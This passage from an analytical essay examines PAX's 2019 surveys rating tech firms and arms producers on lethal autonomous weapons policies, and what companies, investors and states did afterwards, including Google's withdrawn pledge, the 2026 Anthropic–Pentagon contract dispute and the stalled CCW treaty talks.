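A rating mostly measures whether a company has stated a policy and how clearly it told PAX about it. It is a much weaker guide to what the company builds. For example, Leonardo was rated best practice and BAE Systems was not, although both own MBDA jointly with Airbus. MBDA makes the Brimstone missile, which can select its own targets within an assigned area, and Slijper lists the missile as an example beside all three companies.

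Slijper could also give the survey more weight than a company's other statements. DefendTex and UVision had both publicly stressed human control over their loitering munitions, yet his table lists both companies' policies as "unknown". A sales claim is not a policy, and he was right to be wary of industry language that had changed with the public debate. But the answers to his questionnaire also came from companies, so they had the same weakness.

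Medium concern is the least informative label because it covers both military suppliers that deny building lethal autonomous weapons and companies that say nothing but have no known relevant military work. *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019) lists IBM, Apple and Facebook in this group in the tech survey. PAX's press statement announced that IBM was not building such weapons, so on that point its medium rating means something different from the same rating for a company that stayed silent. Klare also describes the group as including military suppliers that refused to answer, although such companies would also fit his description of high concern.

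PAX had no means of checking the answers, since it could not inspect laboratories or read classified contracts, and Slijper acknowledges that much technical information is not public. A company that lied could therefore get a better rating than one that declined to comment. The answers still have some value, because employees, investors and journalists can hold a company to a written denial, and a false one could embarrass the company if it came out. For that reason, the most useful part of the arms survey is probably the table, where Slijper sets each company's statement beside examples of its products. It shows that QinetiQ makes armed ground robots and has a strict policy on them, which is more than its "best practice" rating conveys.

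### Is silence evidence?

When PAX launched the tech survey in August 2019, Slijper asked the press why companies "like Microsoft and Amazon" were "not denying" that they were developing these weapons. The question was good for a campaign, but it also invited readers to treat a missing denial as a sign of guilt.

PAX wrote that Microsoft and Amazon "might be putting the world at risk through killer robot development". The Agence France-Presse story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *US tech giants ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’, study finds*, dropped the "might" and added Intel. Rappler carried the same wording. RTÉ ran a milder version, in which the companies "could spearhead a global AI (artificial intelligence) arms race". The high-concern rating is weak support for either claim, because a tech company could get it by developing relevant technology, working for the military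 and making no commitment, without developing any weapon.

PAX's presentation contributed to the confusion. The report sorted companies by level of concern, but PAX's press statement called Microsoft and Amazon "highest risk", and PAX still describes the report as ranking companies from low to high risk. A lack of information can reasonably be a cause for concern, but the word "risk" suggests that PAX had estimated how likely a company was to contribute to killer robots, and it had no data for that. Gronlund (2019), writing for the Future of Life Institute, presented the ratings as based on each company's responses, although PAX had also rated companies that did not respond.

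Companies ignore questionnaires from campaign groups for many reasons. Lawyers may advise against answering, contracts may be secret, or the e-mail may not reach anyone who feels responsible for it. Silence is useful evidence of wrongdoing only if guilty companies are much more likely to be silent than innocent ones. The arms survey suggests they could not have been, because 39 of 50 companies, or 78 per cent, never replied. If only a few of the 50 were secretly building lethal autonomous weapons and all of those kept quiet, then about 78 per cent of the innocent companies kept quiet too, and silence would multiply the odds of guilt by at most 1 ÷ 0.78, or roughly 1.3. A 10 per cent chance of guilt before the survey would rise to about 12 per cent for a company that did not reply. Silence would be even weaker evidence among the US arms producers, where 15 of 16 did not reply.

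The calculation would change if many of the companies were building such weapons, or if tech companies normally answered letters like PAX's. Nothing in PAX's press statement suggests either, and the objection succeeds on the narrow question of what Microsoft and Amazon were building.

PAX's better reply is that it wasn't trying to detect secret weapons programmes. Daan Kayser said in the press statement that tech companies could contribute to autonomous weapons unless they took measures, and that clear public policies were "an essential strategy to prevent this from happening". He also argued on PAX's behalf, in an opinion article for Clingendael Spectator, that companies should publish where they draw the line so that the debate can be based on facts. On this view, a company that says nothing fails the test whatever it builds, because the lack of a policy is itself the problem. Software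 can pass through several customers before it reaches a weapon, and a company without a rule has no agreed reason to refuse the first sale.

This justifies rating a company on its lack of a policy, but it doesn't justify the press coverage. It also shows that the arms survey was inconsistent. If public commitments are the standard, Caine's remark to journalists and BAE's 2018 letter deserved at least as much weight as the vaguer replies the two companies later sent to PAX.

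Slijper also argued that every company that speaks out strengthens the norm of human control. His best example, from outside the survey, was the BDI, the main association of German industry. In early 2019 it declared that a machine must not make the final decision to use a weapon against a person, and it called on the German government to press for a binding ban. The BDI thus answered PAX's central question publicly before Slijper had sent his questionnaire to any arms producer, though an association can do this more easily than Lockheed Martin can because it has no weapons contracts of its own to lose.

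## What PAX asked of companies, investors and governments, and what they did

PAX wanted companies to do more than answer its questionnaire, but it didn't expect them to solve the problem alone. Slijper thought it was more important for states to agree on a pre-emptive ban than for companies to act. Without a ban, he wrote, arms-race dynamics would probably push less responsible companies to take the human out of the decision. *Slippery Slope* makes formal recommendations only to arms producers, and its summary introduces them with the words "in the meantime".

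### The demands on companies

PAX asked tech companies and arms producers to commit publicly to staying out of lethal autonomous weapons. It cited as a model a pledge the Future of Life Institute published in July 2018. More than 240 companies and organisations had signed the pledge by the time Kayser wrote about the tech survey for PAX.

PAX also wanted each company to turn its promise into a written policy. An ethics committee would assess every new project, and contracts would forbid customers to use the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. This clause matters most in deals with defence ministries and arms producers, because it makes the buyer follow the company's rule too. The advice to the two industries differs only in that tech companies should assess the possible uses of everything they develop, while arms producers should design human control into the weapon. This difference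 makes sense because a company that sells recognition software may not know what the buyer will build with it.

Finally, PAX asked companies to tell employees what they are working on and let them discuss their concerns openly. It also urged tech workers to start such discussions themselves. These discussions can help because an engineer may notice a military use that the ethics committee missed.

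The contract clause is the most enforceable of these measures and probably the hardest to obtain, because a defence ministry has to agree to it. Secrecy may also prevent the supplier from checking whether the ministry complies. PAX's lists don't include an outside audit or steps for a company to take when a customer breaks the clause.

### Slijper's part in the campaign

Slijper campaigned publicly mainly by publishing the research and using it to press companies through the media. In PAX's press release on *Slippery Slope*, he warned that many companies were "on a slippery slope to producing ever more autonomous weapons".

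Slijper's colleagues did much of the other public work. Maaike Beenes wrote the opinion piece that Inter Press Service published that week, *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines*. Beenes (2019) called new international law the most effective way to prevent these weapons. She also wrote that the technology "is designed to keep humans out of the picture", which goes further than Slijper's evidence, since some of the makers in his report advertised the operator's role. Another PAX employee, Roos Boer, delivered the Stop Killer Robots statement at the UN talks in Geneva in September 2025.

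### Google's pledge and its withdrawal

A year before PAX made its demands, Google's staff had shown that informed employees can influence what military work a company takes on. In April 2018, as Klare recounts, thousands of them signed an open letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, which said that "Google should not be in the business of war". Google decided not to renew the contract and then published the AI principles that ruled out weapons. That October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles.

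The letter asked for more than PAX did, because Maven fell outside PAX's definition of an autonomous weapon. The letter didn't stop Maven. The Future of Life Institute's *New Report* (2019) lists Anduril and Clarifai, two US companies that PAX rated as high concern, among those working on the project.

Google then moved back towards military work. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave it a share of JEDI's successor, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons, from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law in the new principles.

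Google had been PAX's leading example of good practice among the large tech companies. Under the 2019 rules, it would now count as a high concern unless it made a new commitment. The pledge lasted less than seven years, and Google could withdraw it without anyone else's consent. This is strong evidence for Slijper's view that voluntary promises can't replace a treaty.

### Other companies since 2019

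In November 2018 Microsoft won a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with up to 100,000 augmented-reality headsets, intended to "increase lethality". Its employees also protested, in an open letter to the company's leaders, but Microsoft kept the contract. Anduril took over the headset programme in 2025, after years of technical trouble. Amazon also stayed in military work. Kayser had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for bidding for JEDI without a policy on how the military could use their technology.

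Anduril, which did not answer the 2019 survey, comes closest to confirming PAX's warning. By 2022 it had moved from software for finding targets to selling its own loitering munitions, which can strike them, though that doesn't show that it builds lethal autonomous weapons.

Milrem, the maker of the THeMIS vehicle, has changed owners since it answered PAX's survey. In 2023 EDGE, a state arms conglomerate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), bought a majority stake. Milrem may well have kept its policy on human control, but EDGE could change it. In a later report, PAX named the UAE as a high-risk destination for weapons.

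### The 2026 dispute over contract terms

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to hold the Pentagon to the kind of clause that PAX had recommended. It refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not agree, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court in March.

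Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence. Better test results could therefore remove his objection. PAX wanted the same clause as Anthropic, but for reasons that such results would not address.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and said that it, too, had kept a limit on autonomous weapons. However, its published wording bars its AI from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't clearly require a human in the loop, so OpenAI's clause may prohibit very little. PAX recommends a clause but doesn't specify how strict it should be, so its recommendation doesn't prevent this.

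Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Staff had also objected in 2018, but the government was now prepared to punish a supplier for refusing. Slijper had expected competition between companies and armies to weaken restraint, and he said much less about pressure from governments as customers.

### The argument over refusing military work

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that the United States would "be in trouble" if big tech companies turned their backs on the Department of Defense. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the headset contract in February 2019, saying that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

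PAX replies that a company can serve the military without enabling lethal autonomous weapons, and its ratings are consistent with this. According to the Future of Life Institute's list, PAX gave its best rating to General Robotics, an Israeli company that makes the Dogo, an armed combat robot. The company's chief executive had told PAX that a human must make the final decision. Hivemapper, a US mapping company, also received the best rating, although its founder wanted Silicon Valley to help the US government stay ahead of authoritarian regimes. He told PAX that humans should be responsible for all lethal decisions.

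This answers Bezos, who argued against a boycott that PAX had never proposed, but it works less well for general-purpose technology. A gun maker can insist on a trigger that only a person can pull, but a cloud company can't easily separate the computing that supports logistics from the computing that supports targeting. Kayser raised concerns about the JEDI bids partly because a Pentagon official had said the programme was about "increasing the lethality of our department". But PAX's test is human control, not lethality, and a soldier who aims better with a headset still controls the weapon.

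Nadella's objection is harder to answer because it concerns who should decide. Voters can't remove a company's board the way they can remove a government that fights badly. Still, a company that declines a contract does not overrule the government, which can buy elsewhere or pass a law. PAX also wants governments to set the rule, and asks companies to act only until then. Nadella's argument is strongest where a company has no serious competitor, because its refusal could then determine what the army can do.

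Critics also say that refusal is pointless because rivals will take the work, and both Maven and the speed of OpenAI's agreement support this claim. But it is in tension with the democratic objection, since a refusal that rivals can cancel out within hours does little to frustrate an elected government. Competition abroad is a more serious problem. A clause in an American contract can't restrain Russia, which, according to Ukrainian investigators, already lets AI choose final targets. PAX has no answer to this for companies, so its case depends on a treaty.

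### Investors

Shareholders can put pressure on companies that ignore campaigners. Slijper returned to this approach in *Invested in War*, a report he wrote with Gerritse and Muñoz, which PAX published in April 2026. The report uses financial research by the consultancy Profundo to examine the five largest European pension funds and the five largest European insurers.

The researchers used six criteria to list 52 states where there was a high risk that imported weapons would be used against civilians. They then identified 14 of the world's largest arms companies that had supplied at least one of these states between 2019 and 2024. Nine had delivered to the UAE and six to Israel. Eight of the ten investors held shares and bonds in these companies, worth a total of €5.9 billion.

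The report's summary describes the eight as five pension funds and three insurers, but its table shows three pension funds and five insurers. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global accounts for more than half the total, at €3.2 billion, and the figures for it date from the end of 2023. By June 2025 the fund had excluded General Dynamics and L3Harris, which made up about €940 million of its holdings in the table. Roughly 16 per cent of the headline total was therefore out of date when PAX published it.

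*Invested in War* is about where weapons go. Its summary doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and its criteria would apply equally to a rifle and a loitering munition sent to the same government. Twelve of the 14 companies had also been in Slijper's 2019 survey of arms producers. One of them, Leonardo, had been rated as best practice in that survey, but Slijper noted at the time that the ratings didn't account for controversial export destinations.

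The written policies on autonomous weapons that PAX wants from companies could prove as weak as their human rights policies. Gerritse and colleagues found in the report that Airbus, General Dynamics, Leonardo, RTX (formerly Raytheon) and Saab appeared to have improved their human rights policies since earlier PAX studies, yet all five had continued to supply states at risk. Similarly, the Norwegian fund was one of only two investors whose policies explicitly mentioned arms sales to controversial destinations, yet it had the largest holdings.

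PAX wants investors to demand that companies change and to sell their holdings if they don't. The same method could work for autonomous weapons, but conditions have become less favourable. World military spending rose by 9.4 per cent in 2024, and arms companies and politicians were urging investors to classify defence as "sustainable". Most of the ten investors had policies only on excluding "controversial weapons", a category that usually follows existing treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore bring them under these policies.

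### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any state can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but can't impose a treaty. The Assembly's 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). A year later, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full General Assembly adopted the text as *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

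| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives another count, apparently from the First Committee in autumn 2026. Support has been overwhelming throughout but has hardly grown, and the votes have not changed the positions of the few states that can block agreement in Geneva.

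The Geneva talks also revealed a disagreement about the purpose of human control. In her September 2025 statement, reproduced in PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), Boer welcomed the draft's recognition that the law requires "context-appropriate human control and judgement". But she objected that states had removed the idea of a general prohibition on weapons without meaningful human control and had tied control more closely to compliance with the law of war. If legal compliance is the only purpose of control, a machine that reliably complied with the law might not need a human. The campaign wants human control as a principle in its own right and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

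In August 2026 Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 5 September, after talks led by the Netherlands, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The same number have ratified the CCW, so the agreement presumably included Russia and the United States. States had often cited the lack of an agreed definition as a reason to wait, and that reason is now much weaker.

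UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. The CCW's review conference in November instead agreed to two more years of talks, with no commitment to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The treaty's supporters gave up a lot in the wording. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained the outcome to Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. States are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but the text does not use the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. Russia had also blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European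 Union's speaking rights, so the whole week took place informally.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement". She has a point, since states now have a mandate to work on an instrument, whereas the 2025 resolution referred only to its elements. But Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down", which is a fairer description because the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and one state can still block it.

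Some supporters of a treaty are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW, according to Rauf. Norway and other states set the precedent with the Oslo Process, negotiating the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention after talks there had stalled. Rauf expects the decision to depend on what the next two years produce. States that left could write a stricter treaty and finish it sooner, but Russia and the United States, which Deen names as the main opponents, would be unlikely to join. Slijper had wanted a treaty to relieve the pressure of an arms race. Without those two countries, the treaty could influence some of the armies under the most pressure only through stigma. It would also come too late to be the pre-emptive ban he asked for in 2019 if the reports of autonomous attacks in Ukraine are correct.
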